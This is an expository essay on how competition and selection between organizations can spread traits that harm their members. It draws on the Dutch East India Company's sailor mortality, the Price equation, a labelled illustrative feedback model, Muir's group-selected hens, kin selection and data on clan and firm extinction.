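# When Selection Between Organizations Harms the People Inside Them

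## Organizations, their members and selection

Firms, states, villages and other lasting organizations compete for money, land, recruits and influence. Some grow, conquer their neighbors or attract imitators while others shrink or vanish, and over time the rules and habits of the successful ones become common. Evolutionary theorists call this process selection between groups. It can spread rules that members welcome, but it can also spread rules that hurt them, since what makes an organization bigger or stronger does not necessarily improve its members' lives. The subject has become more pressing as AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) take over work from employees, officials and soldiers, because an organization that needs fewer people may lose less by treating them badly.

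The Dutch East India Company is an old example of an organization that prospered while the people at the bottom of it suffered. In 1602 the Dutch government pressed six private trading companies to merge and gave the new Company a monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia. It grew into the largest commercial enterprise of the next two centuries (Gaastra, 1997, *The Dutch East India Company A Reluctant Discoverer*). Its sales of Asian goods in Europe brought in 103 million guilders in the 1680s and 127 million in the 1690s. Its Asian branch lost money from 1692 onward, but the Company's finances were sound at its centenary in 1702.

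About 43,000 people sailed for Asia on Dutch East India Company ships in the 1690s, and 9.2 percent of them died on the way, according to Bruijn (2009) in *Ship's Surgeons of the Dutch East India Company*. He puts the rate for 1690 to 1695 at 20 percent. The likely cause was typhus, which body lice carry. A ship 160 feet long might hold 300 men or more, who slept in hammocks hung side by side on a deck with hardly any fresh air. The Council of the Indies, the Company's government in Batavia (now Jakarta), did not react at first, apparently because the deaths did not disrupt business in Asia. Recruitment continued. The directors decided every year how many new men to send, as Knaap and den Heijer (2025) describe in *VOC Soldiers and Seamen*.

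In these years the Company succeeded more in size than in profit. Koot (2017), in *The VOC, the Dutch East India Company, 1602-1799*, reports that after 1650 its investors earned about 3.5 to 4 percent a year, close to the return on government bonds. But its fleets carried about 4,000 men a year out of Europe in the 1660s and about 7,200 by the 1720s. Organizational success here means how far an organization survives, grows, founds offshoots, absorbs rivals or gets copied. The question is when competition for such success makes harmful traits common.

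### What counts as harm, and to whom

A trait of an organization is harmful if it lowers its members' welfare (their health, income, freedom and chances of survival) compared with a feasible alternative arrangement. A louse-free fleet is not a fair standard for 1692, because nobody knew then that lice carried typhus. Lemon juice is a fairer standard, because the Swedish East India Company used it regularly from 1743 and recorded only two deaths from scurvy between 1733 and 1767. Dutch ships, Bruijn notes, carried too little of it. Stills that made fresh water from seawater are harder to judge. Dysentery was rare on the ships that had them, but they raised the risk of fire and gave off unbearable heat in the tropics, so they would also have harmed the sailors in some ways.

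Sometimes the people in charge were offered an alternative and refused it. Malaria struck Batavia hard in the 1730s, and deaths in the city rose from 12 percent of the number of new arrivals in 1714–1719 to 29 percent in 1734–1739. In 1768 a member of the Council proposed a new hospital at the Cape of Good Hope, where soldiers could get used to the climate, and stricter checks to keep sick recruits from sailing. The directors found this too costly. The stay at the Cape might have done little against malaria, but the checks look more promising, at least against typhus. The Company was no longer thriving by then, and Koot describes its profits after 1730 as tiny, so the refusal is a different case from the neglect of the 1690s.

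Many recruits were destitute, and labor brokers whom the Dutch nicknamed "soul sellers" fed and housed them on credit until a ship left. Such a man may well have been better off signing on than staying ashore, which explains why he went. The crowding below deck could still have harmed him, because the relevant comparison is with how he would have fared if the Company had put fewer men on each ship.

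"Members" are the people who work in an organization, live under it or are governed by it, such as sailors, employees, citizens and serfs. Owners and rulers do not count as members where their interests differ from those of the people below them. What helps the organization may not help its owners, either. In its first twenty years the Company paid shareholders less than it had promised and invested the money in Asia, which Gaastra counts among the reasons for its early success. Outsiders are not members. When the Company conquered the Banda Islands in 1621, it killed or expelled almost everyone who lived there, then set up plantations worked by slaves. The Bandanese were outsiders harmed by a rival power, but the slaves lived under the Company's rule, so harm to them counts as harm to members.

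### What selection requires

Selection needs variation, inheritance and differential success. In *Multilevel cultural evolution*, Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues (2023) trace this definition to Darwin and call inheritance "replication". They stress that it can work through genes or anything else that carries a trait forward.

Variation among organizations means that they differ in how they do things. Among the East India companies, for example, Swedish ships carried 100 to 150 men and few soldiers, while Dutch ships were packed with troops for the colonies.

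Inheritance means that a trait outlasts the people who hold it at any one time, or passes to another organization. For example, a physician named Bontius set up the basic structure of the Company's medical service in the early seventeenth century, with all the Company's surgeons in Asia answering to a Head of Surgery in Batavia. By Bruijn's account, that structure survived through many generations of surgeons, for as long as the Company did and well into the nineteenth century. Scholars dispute whether firms and states in general pass on their traits faithfully enough for selection to build on them.

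Differential success means that the trait itself affects how well the organization does. If crowding on ships killed many men but neither helped nor hurt a company against its rivals, selection could not act on it.

### How an organization's traits spread

When an organization grows, more people live under its rules, even if no other organization adopts those rules. The Company nearly doubled its labor force in an expansion that began in the 1680s.

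An organization can also found offshoots. In 1652 the Dutch East India Company planted a colony at the Cape of Good Hope to resupply its ships. The settlement soon had a hospital and later a medicine store like the one in Batavia, but it did not copy Batavia exactly. Batavia's hospital board took an active part in running its hospital, while the managers at the Cape mostly left theirs alone.

Conquest replaces one organization's practices with another's. When the Dutch took Colombo, in Ceylon, from the Portuguese in 1656, the town already had a Portuguese hospital, but the Dutch preferred to build their own.

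Practices can also spread by imitation, without one organization outgrowing or defeating another. Surgeons in both the French and the Dutch companies used to steal medicines from the ships' chests and sell them. The French company put the chests under the captain's control until the ship had sailed, and the Dutch soon did the same. Imitation is the quickest of the three routes, but people who copy a successful rival often cannot tell which of its habits made it successful, so they can copy harmful habits along with useful ones.

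How an organization grows affects its members. A company that grows by hiring has to find people willing to join, or brokers willing to trap people into joining, but a conqueror gains new subjects whether they like its rules or not.

### Selection, chance and choice

To show that selection between organizations made a harmful trait common, one has to show that organizations with the trait did better than those without it, and because of it. The Company's death rate is an unconvincing example. Bruijn gives 7.3 percent for its outward voyages in the eighteenth century. The French company lost nearly 14 percent between 1725 and 1770, the Swedish company 12.2 percent between 1731 and 1766, and the small Ostend company, from what is now Belgium, about 8 percent. If deadly voyages had given a company an advantage, the Company, the biggest of the four, would probably not have had the lowest rate.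 The comparison is rough, since the routes differed and the French records are thin, but it suggests that selection did not favor high mortality. The 1690s show only that an organization can prosper while many of its members die.

Chance is another possible cause. The historian P. H. van der Brug argues that fishponds dug along the coast near Batavia from 1733 held stagnant salt water, which bred the mosquitoes that carry the worst form of malaria. Bruijn largely accepts this explanation, though the city's hospital was already treating more than 700 patients in 1731. Nobody dug the ponds to kill soldiers, and no company had beaten its rivals by digging them. Chance can also change what is common across a population of organizations. If a storm sinks the fleet that happens to have the healthiest ships, its practices are lost too. Such accidents matter most when there are few competitors.

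Biologists call random change of this sort "drift". It has no preferred direction, so a steady decline in how organizations treat their members would be evidence against it. The term can mislead because, in ordinary English, an institution "drifts" when it changes slowly in one direction, usually for the worse.

Harm can also come from deliberate choice. The directors who turned down the proposals of 1768 knew about the deaths and weighed them against the expense. Choice and selection are sometimes hard to distinguish, because managers consider their rivals when they choose, and their choices supply much of the variation on which selection works. A useful test is to ask whether an organization that chose better would have kept its place. If so, the remedy is better management. If rivals would have overtaken it, replacing the managers changes little, since the next ones face the same pressure.

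### A short history of group selection

The idea that groups compete and that their traits spread as a result dates back to Darwin, who wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a tribe with a new weapon would grow and supplant other tribes. For about a century biologists used the idea loosely. In the best-known case, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals limit their breeding when their numbers grow too high, to the benefit of the whole population. In *For the Good of the Species*, Turchin, who supports the modern theory, calls this "naïve" group selection. Its adherents pointed to a trait's benefit to the group without working out its effect on the individuals who carried it.

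George C. Williams worked out how selection within groups can oppose selection between them in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). If most animals in a group restrain themselves and a few do not, the unrestrained ones leave more offspring, so their kind takes over within the group, even if the group as a whole then suffers. Groups of restrained animals might outlast the others, and Williams accepted that only selection between groups could produce traits designed for the group's benefit, but he judged it nearly always too weak to matter. Richard Dawkins brought the argument to a wide audience in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and Turchin remembers that only a few heretics believed in group selection when he was a graduate student in the early 1980s.

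David Sloan Wilson, one of the dissenters, and the philosopher Elliott Sober revived group selection in the 1990s as multilevel selection. Their version accepts Williams's point about selection within groups but weighs it against selection between groups. Wilson and colleagues quote a summary: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." Which tendency wins depends on their relative strength, which can be calculated with a formula called the Price equation. Many biologists remain unpersuaded. Turchin concedes that most of them may still reject group selection, and he partly agrees with them about genes, since he thinks genetic selection between groups is uncommon in nature today.

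Selection between groups works differently on culture than on genes. Researchers began to build mathematical models of cultural evolution in the 1970s, borrowing from population genetics, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the approach at length in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Migration is a serious obstacle to selection on genetic differences between groups, because newcomers bring their genes and have children, and the groups grow alike until there are no differences left to select. With culture, people who move to a new place tend to copy what the majority there does, and the locals may punish those who don't, so groups can stay different despite migration. A defeated group's customs can also disappear without the death of its members, who learn the victor's customs instead.

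Most of this literature tries to explain something welcome, human cooperation in societies of millions. Wilson and colleagues, who advocate the theory and want to apply it, treat the single organism as the best example of a group unified by selection, because its cells work almost entirely for the benefit of the whole. The comparison is less encouraging for a group's members, since a body can be in excellent health while constantly shedding and replacing its cells.

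## When selection favors a trait that costs the members

George Price published the Price equation in the early 1970s. It splits the change in a trait into a part that comes from some groups doing better than others and a part that comes from change inside the groups. The equation applies to both hens and trading companies, and it helps explain when a trait that hurts a group's members will still spread.

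### The Price equation

For a population of groups of equal size, the equation is

W̄Δz̄ = Cov(W_g, z_g) + E(W_g Δz_g)

The letter z stands for the trait, and z_g is the amount of it in group g, such as the share of members who have it. W_g is the group's success over one round, which for animals is usually a generation. A bar marks an average over the whole population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average amount of the trait from one round to the next. Dividing the right-hand side by the average success, W̄, gives Δz̄.

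The first term on the right, the covariance between success and the trait, is selection between groups. It is positive if groups with more of the trait tend to do better, negative if they tend to do worse, and zero if there is no such pattern. The second term multiplies the change inside each group, Δz_g, by the group's success and averages the results, so a change inside a thriving group counts for more than the same change inside a failing one. It covers selection within groups and any change that occurs because members copy or inherit the trait imperfectly. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) uses a version that leaves out imperfect copying, so its second term is only selection within groups.

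*Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) gives an example in which animals live in pairs. An animal that neither gives nor receives help has three offspring. An altruist has one fewer offspring but helps its partner have four more. Two selfish animals therefore have three offspring each, and two altruists have six each. In a mixed pair, the altruist has two and its selfish partner has seven.

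With one pair of each kind, half of the six animals are altruists, and the average success is 4.5 offspring per animal. The covariance is 0.5, which is positive because pairs with more altruists have more offspring. The second term is about −0.42, because altruists make up half of the mixed pair but only two of its nine offspring. The sum is 0.08, and dividing by 4.5 gives a rise of almost two percentage points in the altruists' share. A direct count gives the same result, since 14 of the 27 offspring, or 51.9 percent, are altruists.

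If the animals pair up at random instead, half of all pairs are mixed. The first term falls to 0.375, the second falls to −0.625, and altruists fall to 44.4 percent of the next generation. The payoffs are the same as before, but altruism declines because more altruists now live with selfish partners.

A trait can have a positive covariance with group success without having helped the groups that had it. Gardner describes a slightly harmful gene that spreads because it happens to be common among animals in good condition. He proposes comparing only individuals that are alike in other respects and then combining the results. He compares this to graduate admissions at the University of California at Berkeley, where women were much less likely than men to get in overall. Women tended to apply to departments with low admission rates, and the gap vanished within departments. Similarly, a trading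 company that fed its crews badly might have prospered because it held the best harbors. To find out whether the bad food helped, one would have to compare the company with others that had equally good harbors but fed their crews better.

The first term can also be positive when living in a group has no effect on success. If strong animals happen to live together, their group does well, though each of them would have done just as well elsewhere. Some biologists therefore prefer contextual analysis, which tests whether a group's makeup affects success after allowing for each individual's own trait. But Kramer and Meunier point out that this method can indicate group selection even when all groups are equally productive.

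### Two ways to count a group's success

So far, a group's success has meant the number of offspring per member, but a group can also succeed by founding new groups. John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished the two kinds of selection in 1988, and the philosopher Samir Okasha developed the distinction in a 2006 book. Biologists call them multilevel selection 1 and 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, Damuth and Heisler blamed "needless controversy" on researchers who failed to separate the different aims of their studies.

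Gardner repeats an example of Okasha's in which two groups each produce twelve offspring. The first group's offspring form four groups of three, and the second group's form three groups of four. The two parent groups are equally successful if success is measured by the number of individual offspring, but the first is more successful if it is measured by the number of offspring groups.

If a group's success is its average number of offspring per member, it cannot rise when members do worse on average, but some members can still lose. The altruist in a mixed pair has two offspring instead of the three it could have had, while the pair's average rises from three to 4.5. Selection of this kind can therefore favor a trait that harms its bearer, if the other members together gain more than the bearer loses.

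A group can be more successful at founding new groups even when its members fare worse. Suppose two trading companies have a hundred sailors each. One feeds its sailors well, loses five a year to death and opens one new trading post in ten years. The other spends less on food and surgeons, loses ten a year and hires replacements, but uses the savings to open two posts in the same period. The harsher company founds twice as many posts, although its sailors die at twice the rate.

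In the 1970s, Michael Wade put flour beetles into groups at random and then selected whole groups, in some lines for large populations and in others for small ones. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes the experiment, in which selection worked in both directions. In the lines bred for small populations, a group gained descendants because its members had multiplied less than those of other groups. This competition was artificial, because Wade decided what counted as success. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* notes that researchers often impose selection on whole groups in this way.

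"Doing worse" has meant dying sooner or leaving fewer offspring. Neither count directly measures other parts of members' welfare, so members can be numerous but miserable. The contrast between the two counts concerns survival and reproduction, where it holds by definition.

Gardner thinks biologists can do without the distinction. He measures a group's success by the genes it can expect to contribute to distant generations. The total is the same whether one adds it up over the group's individual offspring or over its daughter groups. For animals this is a strong argument. A group that produces many small, starving daughter groups may look successful for a generation, but if they die it will have few descendants by either count.

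An organization's members need not descend from earlier members. The Dutch East India Company's sailors, for example, were mostly outside recruits, not the children of earlier crews. An organization that recruits from outside can keep opening branches while its members die childless, as long as the supply of recruits lasts. The number of its offshoots, or of people under its rules, can therefore rise for a long time while its members fare badly.

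### A model of harm and feedback

Organizations do lose something when they harm their members, since sick people work badly, unhappy people leave and dead people need replacing. The easiest way to see how large that loss must be to keep a harmful trait from spreading is with a small model, which, like its numbers, is invented here for illustration.

Suppose that a trait adds an amount a to an organization's success and lowers its members' welfare by h. Let k be the success that the organization loses when its members' welfare falls by one unit. This is the feedback strength. The trait's net advantage is then

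a − kh

and the trait spreads if this is above zero, which means that k must be smaller than a divided by h. With a = 0.3 and h = 0.4, the dividing line is at k = 0.75.

Suppose half of the organizations start with the trait, and those without it have a success of 1 per round. If k is 1, the organizations with the trait have a success of 1 + 0.3 − 0.4, or 0.9, and their share falls to 0.45 out of 0.95, or 47.4 percent, after one round. If k is 0.5, their success is 1.1 and their share rises to 0.55 out of 1.05, or 52.4 percent. These small changes compound over successive rounds.

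| Feedback strength (k) | Net advantage of the trait | Share after 1 round | Share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 47.4% | 25.9% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 52.4% | 72.2% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 56.5% | 93.2% |

At k = 0.5, the average success of the organizations rises from 1.05 to 1.07 over the ten rounds, but the average loss of welfare also rises, from 0.20 to 0.29. Someone who looked only at the organizations' growth would conclude that things were improving.

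When k is zero, an organization loses nothing when its members suffer, so a trait that does ten times as much damage to them as another with the same advantage would spread just as fast. Selection still does not favor the harm itself, because a harmful trait needs some advantage, a, to spread.

Feedback also determines whether traits that help members but directly reduce the organization's success will spread. Suppose that a hospital directly lowers an organization's success by 0.1 and raises its members' welfare by 0.4. Hospitals spread if k is above 0.25 and disappear if it is below. A fall in k from 0.5 to 0.2 would therefore strengthen the harmful trait and also turn hospitals from an advantage into a disadvantage.

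So far, organizations with the trait have always kept it, which makes the second term of the Price equation zero. In real organizations, members resist by striking, cheating, petitioning or quietly ignoring a rule. If they get rid of the trait in 5 percent of the organizations that have it each round, then at k = 0.5 the share ends the round at 49.8 percent instead of rising to 52.4 percent. In the Price equation, selection between organizations contributes 0.025 and the members' resistance contributes −0.0275, so the share falls slightly.

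The trait persists, though, because as it becomes rarer, each organization that has it competes against more organizations that lack it, and so gains a larger relative advantage. At this rate of resistance, the trait's share settles at 45 percent. To eliminate it, members would have to remove it from about 9 percent of the organizations in each round.

Change inside a group can protect members from a trait that harms them, although the debate about altruism usually treats such change as the threat because it lets selfish individuals take over. A ruler who bans strikes or punishes deserters weakens that protection. In the model, if resistance ended completely and k stayed at 0.5, the trait would spread from 45 percent of organizations toward all of them.

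The model has several limitations. It treats k as a constant, but a small cut in rations may do a shipowner no harm, while a large one leaves too few men to work the ship. Feedback that strengthens as the harm increases would stop a trait at moderate severity. The model also assumes that treating members badly hurts the organization in the same round in which it gains. If the damage to the organization comes years later, a harmful trait can spread widely first, especially among organizations that copy whichever rival is growing fastest. Finally, the model doesn't include an estimate of k for any real case. In human societies, k depends on such things as how easily people can leave and how much their rulers need their work.

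### Hens selected by the cage

Selection between groups can also be very good for the members. The best-known example is an experiment that William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, began with White Leghorn hens in 1982. Hens caged together peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. Trimming injures tissue and causes pain, and Muir wanted to know whether breeding could make it unnecessary.

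Breeders usually select the most productive individuals, which works badly if a hen produces more by harming her neighbors. The geneticist Bruce Griffing had shown in theory that if the genes that make an animal productive also make it harm its companions, selecting the best individuals will make the animals more harmful to one another. Muir put each rooster's daughters together in their own cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed.

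Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports that yearly mortality in the group cages fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth. Mortality was 9.1 percent among hens of an unselected line that lived alone, with no cagemates to peck them. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days a year. Eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237, because the hens lived longer and laid more often. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

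Researchers compared Muir's hens with the unselected line and with a modern commercial line, without trimming any beaks. According to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014), Muir's hens came from the same commercial line, sampled twenty years earlier, and the company had since continued to select that line for productivity in single-bird cages. This comparison was less direct than the one in many popular accounts, which describe a parallel experiment in which Muir bred from the best individual hens and produced a line of killers.

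The modern commercial hens laid the most eggs when caged alone. In cages of twelve, 89 percent of them had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54 percent of the unselected hens and 20 percent of the hens Muir had bred by selecting whole cages. Twenty years of commercial breeding may have changed the modern line in several ways, so its death rate is weaker evidence about selection on individuals than a parallel experiment would have given. The difference between the unselected hens and Muir's hens is stronger evidence that selecting whole cages reduced deaths, because both lines came from the same stock.

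Muir's hens benefited because he selected families for survival as well as for eggs. A hen that died stopped laying, which also lowered the number of eggs per hen housed, since that figure counts every hen that entered the cage. In the model's terms, he gave k a high value. Wade rewarded the opposite when he selected beetle groups for small populations. Both men selected between groups, but the effect on the members depended on what made a group successful.

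Muir's hens lived longer and coped better with heat, but a standard cage still gave them no room to bathe in dust or build a nest, and being able to do so has little effect on how many eggs a hen lays. Muir and colleagues suggest that farmers might be able to keep more of these gentler birds in the same space. That would increase output, but the hens would lose some of what they had gained.

### Workers that leave no offspring

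Most members of ant, bee and termite colonies do not breed. *Ronald Fisher and group selection* presents it as a puzzle that they give up their own reproduction to help raise their queen's offspring. A colony can flourish, and produce the young queens and males that start new colonies, while nearly all its members die without offspring.

Darwin saw that it was hard to explain how selection can shape an animal that never reproduces. In Gardner's account, a colony's fertile members carry inherited tendencies that only its sterile workers display. A colony whose workers forage well raises more young queens and males, which pass on the tendency to produce such workers. Cattle breeders rely on the same principle when they rate a bull for milk yield, a trait he passes on but only his daughters show.

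A worker insect's infertility doesn't harm her colony as long as the queen goes on laying, but her death deprives it of a forager. So there is no single k for everything that can happen to a member, and feedback may protect one part of her welfare and not another. Similarly, the Dutch East India Company needed sailors who could haul ropes, but it had little reason to care whether they saw their families again.

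However, sterility probably does not harm a worker ant in the sense that matters here. Nobody knows whether she would be better off breeding alone. Her work also helps pass on her own genes, because the queen's offspring are usually her brothers and sisters. A sailor has no comparable stake in a company. Still, an insect colony can be very successful even though most of its members never reproduce, so a group's success is poor evidence of how its members fare.

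Insect colonies keep their internal conflicts in check. In some species, workers police one another by stopping other workers from breeding. Gardner argues that groups will look as if designed for their own success only if something, such as policing or the genetic identity of all members, almost entirely abolishes selection within them. Biologists who study how single cells became bodies, which they call a transition in individuality, look for the same kind of limits on internal conflict. These limits allow a group to do things that a loose crowd could not, but they also remove members' means of resisting a trait that harms them.

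### The kin selection objection

Many biologists would explain both the hens and the ants without mentioning group selection. Muir's cages held half-sisters, and worker insects raise their own relatives. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to relatives likely to carry the same gene. His rule is that the gene spreads when rb is greater than c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Biologists call this kin selection. Those who prefer this explanation object that multilevel selection adds only a confusing vocabulary to it.

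The two theories give the same results for the pairs of altruists and selfish animals. Relatedness (r), in the broad modern sense, is how much more likely altruists are than selfish animals to have an altruistic partner. With one pair of each kind, two of the three altruists have an altruistic partner, compared with one of the three selfish animals, so r is two thirds minus one third, or one third. The benefit (b) is 4 and the cost (c) is 1, so rb − c is one third and altruism spreads. Multiplying one third by the variance of the trait, 0.25, gives about 0.08, the same total as before. With random pairing, r is zero, so rb − c is −1 and altruism declines, as before.

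One can divide the Price equation into effects on oneself and effects on relatives, as in kin selection, or into selection within groups and selection between them, as in multilevel selection, and the total stays the same. Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, quotes Jonathan Birch and Okasha, who judged that most researchers on social evolution accept this equivalence. If the theories are equivalent, evidence for one cannot count against the other. Kramer and Meunier think that kin selection's longer record of use in research partly justifies biologists' preference for it.

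Experiments do not clearly distinguish between the theories, either. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, bred quail for weight at 43 days and kept them sixteen to a cage. In one line the cage-mates had the same father, and in the other they came from different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of breeding in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6 percent in the family cages and 8.5 percent in the mixed ones. Relatedness made selection more effective, as both theories predict. Wade's beetles responded to group selection even though he had formed the groups at random. But kin selection theorists now count any genetic similarity as relatedness, whatever its source, and beetles that hatch in the same group often share parents.

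A better reply is that the proof of equivalence covers only one way of counting a group's success. Kramer and Meunier note that the usual derivation defines it as the average success of the group's members. The proof does not cover selection in which groups succeed by producing more groups. Burton Simon and colleagues argue that kin selection models cannot track what happens when groups split, merge or die out at different times. The two theories may give the same results over any short interval between such events and still give different results in the long run. Gardner, whose measure of success removes the difference between these two ways of counting success, would not accept this argument, and biologists have not settled the question.

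Two methods can also give the same total even though one describes the causes better. Kramer and Meunier suggest that kin selection fits best when individuals succeed or fail separately and the group's success is the sum of theirs, as with relatives who meet briefly in pairs. Multilevel selection fits better when the group succeeds or fails as a whole and this determines how its members fare. Organizations often work this way. When a trading company goes bankrupt, for example, good and bad sailors all lose their wages.

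Hamilton's rule is awkward to apply to a company's rules. It can classify directors who cut rations as selfish, since they gain and the sailors lose. But the spread of short rations depends on whether companies that adopt them outgrow the others or attract imitators, and on whether the policy survives a change of directors. It doesn't depend on how many children the directors have or how closely they are related to the crew.

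## Whether firms, states and cultures undergo selection

Muir and Wade made sure that their hens and beetles met the conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and differential success. Clans, companies and states meet them to very different degrees.

### Extinct clans in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made the best-known attempt to measure how fast selection works on cultures. In 1995 they used ethnographers' records to estimate how often groups in New Guinea had died out. Turchin summarizes the results in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Depending on the people, between 1.6 and 31.3 percent of clans disappeared per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 percent and a figure of 18 percent among the Mae Enga. A clan typically ended when it lost a war to a neighbor and most of its members survived by scattering to other clans where they had relatives.

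Soltis and his colleagues estimated that at such rates a custom that helped groups survive would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose a custom protects clans completely, clans without it die out at the median rate, and all surviving clans are equally likely to settle the vacant land. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then rises by a fifth each generation. For the custom to spread from 10 percent of clans to 90 percent, that ratio has to grow 81-fold, which takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. A custom that only halves the risk of extinction would take about 1,150 years. At the lowest measured extinction rate, even a custom that protects clans completely would take almost 7,000 years.

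Selection by extinction is too slow to explain a custom that became common within a century or two. It might explain gradual changes over thousands of years, such as the growth of larger societies.

Turchin doubts that selection between clans did even this much in New Guinea. The clans that fought one another mostly belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. Whole peoples rarely disappeared, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. When one Enga clan destroys another, the customs all Enga share become neither more nor less common. Turchin attributes this pattern to the mountains and forests, which kept wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples spread their languages across thousands of kilometers and drove out the earlier ones. His objection applies to customs that all the clans of a people share. Clans could still differ in other ways, such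 as how they settled quarrels, and selection could act on those differences, but extinction rates alone don't show that it did.

### How much groups differ

The Price equation gives a condition for how different groups have to be. Suppose that people who follow a custom do worse than others in their own group, but that the group does better the more of its people follow it. The custom spreads if

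group gain / individual cost > (1 − F) / F

F, which geneticists write F_ST, is the share of variation in the custom that lies between groups. The individual cost is the difference in success between followers and non-followers in the same group. The group gain is the difference in average success between a group in which everyone follows the custom and one in which nobody does. The gain has to be 99 times the cost if F is 0.01, but only nine times the cost if F is 0.1.

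In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath calculated F for answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and compared it with F for genes. Between neighboring countries, which are the most likely to compete, F was roughly ten times as high for culture as for genes. This is the main quantitative reason to think that selection between groups matters more for culture than for genes.

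The result depends on the groups compared. Among ethnic groups, only about 1 to 2 percent of the variation in survey answers lies between groups, so the gain would have to be about 50 to 100 times the loss. A high share of variation between groups can be misleading. Supporters of different parties disagree sharply about immigration, but people often choose a party because they already agree with it. Customs may also change gradually with distance, so that two distant villages look like separate groups even though no boundary lies between them.

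Surveys of attitudes probably understate the differences between organizations, because a formal rule applies to everyone in the organization that has it. If one company fines its workers for lateness and another doesn't, all the variation in that rule lies between the companies. F is then 1, and the right-hand side of the condition is zero. The rule therefore meets the condition if it helps the company that has it, though the workers may not put up with it.

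Customs can also last long enough for slow selection to act on them. Walker and colleagues (2012) estimated that cultural traits among speakers of the Tupi languages of South America usually changed less than once in 2,000 years, which is longer than the 600 years in the calculation above. Guglielmino and colleagues (1995) compared 47 customs in 277 African societies and found that rules of family and kinship mostly followed a society's linguistic ancestry, while the division of labor between men and women depended more on neighboring societies. So some customs pass from parent societies to their descendants, as selection by extinction requires, but others spread between neighbors.

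### Copying

A custom can spread by groups copying it from one another, which doesn't require any group to die. If copying raises the ratio of groups with the custom to groups without it by 5 percent a year, the custom goes from 10 to 90 percent of groups in 90 years, instead of the 600 it would take through groups dying out.

But people can copy only what they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives an example from harbor gangs, the local groups of fishers that defend stretches of the coast. Neighboring gangs can see the antenna on a boat and start using radios too. They can't see a good bookkeeping system from the next harbor, but it may still become common if gangs that fail to develop one tend to disappear.

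Even when parts of an institution are visible, the whole is harder to copy than a single device. Outsiders seldom see all the rules working together, and a village can't try a new system of courts on three families first.

Copying between organizations also protects members less than one might expect. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares some learned traits to viruses because they can spread whether or not they benefit their hosts. Copying a successful organization should be safer than copying at random, but rivals usually notice success in the form of size or wealth. A shipowner, for example, could count a competitor's ships in the harbor more easily than he could find out how many men had died aboard them.

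### What firms inherit and what they survive on

Companies disappear much faster than clans. Daepp, Hamilton, West and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms and found that half were gone within about ten years. At that rate, 82 percent would be gone after 25 years, compared with the 16.7 percent of clans that a typical New Guinea people lost over the same length of time. Many of the companies merged or sold themselves, though, and a buyer may keep the practices of a firm it absorbs.

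In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that firms inherit routines, which play roughly the part of genes. Routines are settled ways of setting prices, ordering stock, hiring people or choosing research projects. Much of a routine exists only in employees' skills and their habits of working together. It can outlast the people who started it, because newcomers learn it on the job, and a rival can't easily acquire it by hiring away a few employees. Routines are less stable than genes, because a firm whose profits fall will look for new routines and pass on the ones it finds.

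The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that selection favors organizations with rigid structures. They reasoned that customers, lenders and employees prefer an organization that performs reliably and can account for its actions, which requires a stable structure. An organization that rebuilds its structure becomes less reliable and almost as likely to fail as a new one, so most survivors have changed little. If this is right, industries change largely because new firms replace old ones. But if managers can remake a firm at will, its current rules may have had nothing to do with its past success, and selection has much less influence on which rules persist.

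Klepper and Sleeper (2005) found that laser companies inherited capabilities from the firms their founders had worked for. Mortality figures give weaker support for selection. In the North American data, old companies were as likely to disappear in a given year as young ones. If some companies had lasting advantages in survival, the others should have died first and mortality should have fallen with age. Either listed companies differ little in what keeps them alive, or their advantages soon fade.

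Economists often assume that competition weeds out inefficient producers. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, tested this in industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Most earlier studies had measured productivity by revenue, which can be misleading. Suppose two bakeries have the same staff and ovens. One bakes 1,000 loaves a day and sells them at $2, while the other bakes 800 and sells them at $3 because it has no rival nearby. A revenue measure ranks the second as more productive, even though it bakes less bread with the same resources. Foster and colleagues found that survival was more closely tied to profitability than to productivity. Efficiency and demand both affected survival, and the revenue-based method had mixed up the two and understated the effect of each.

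Competition selects producers for profit, which has many sources. A bakery can stay open because it has a better oven, because its customers are loyal, or because it pays lower wages and its bakers still stay.

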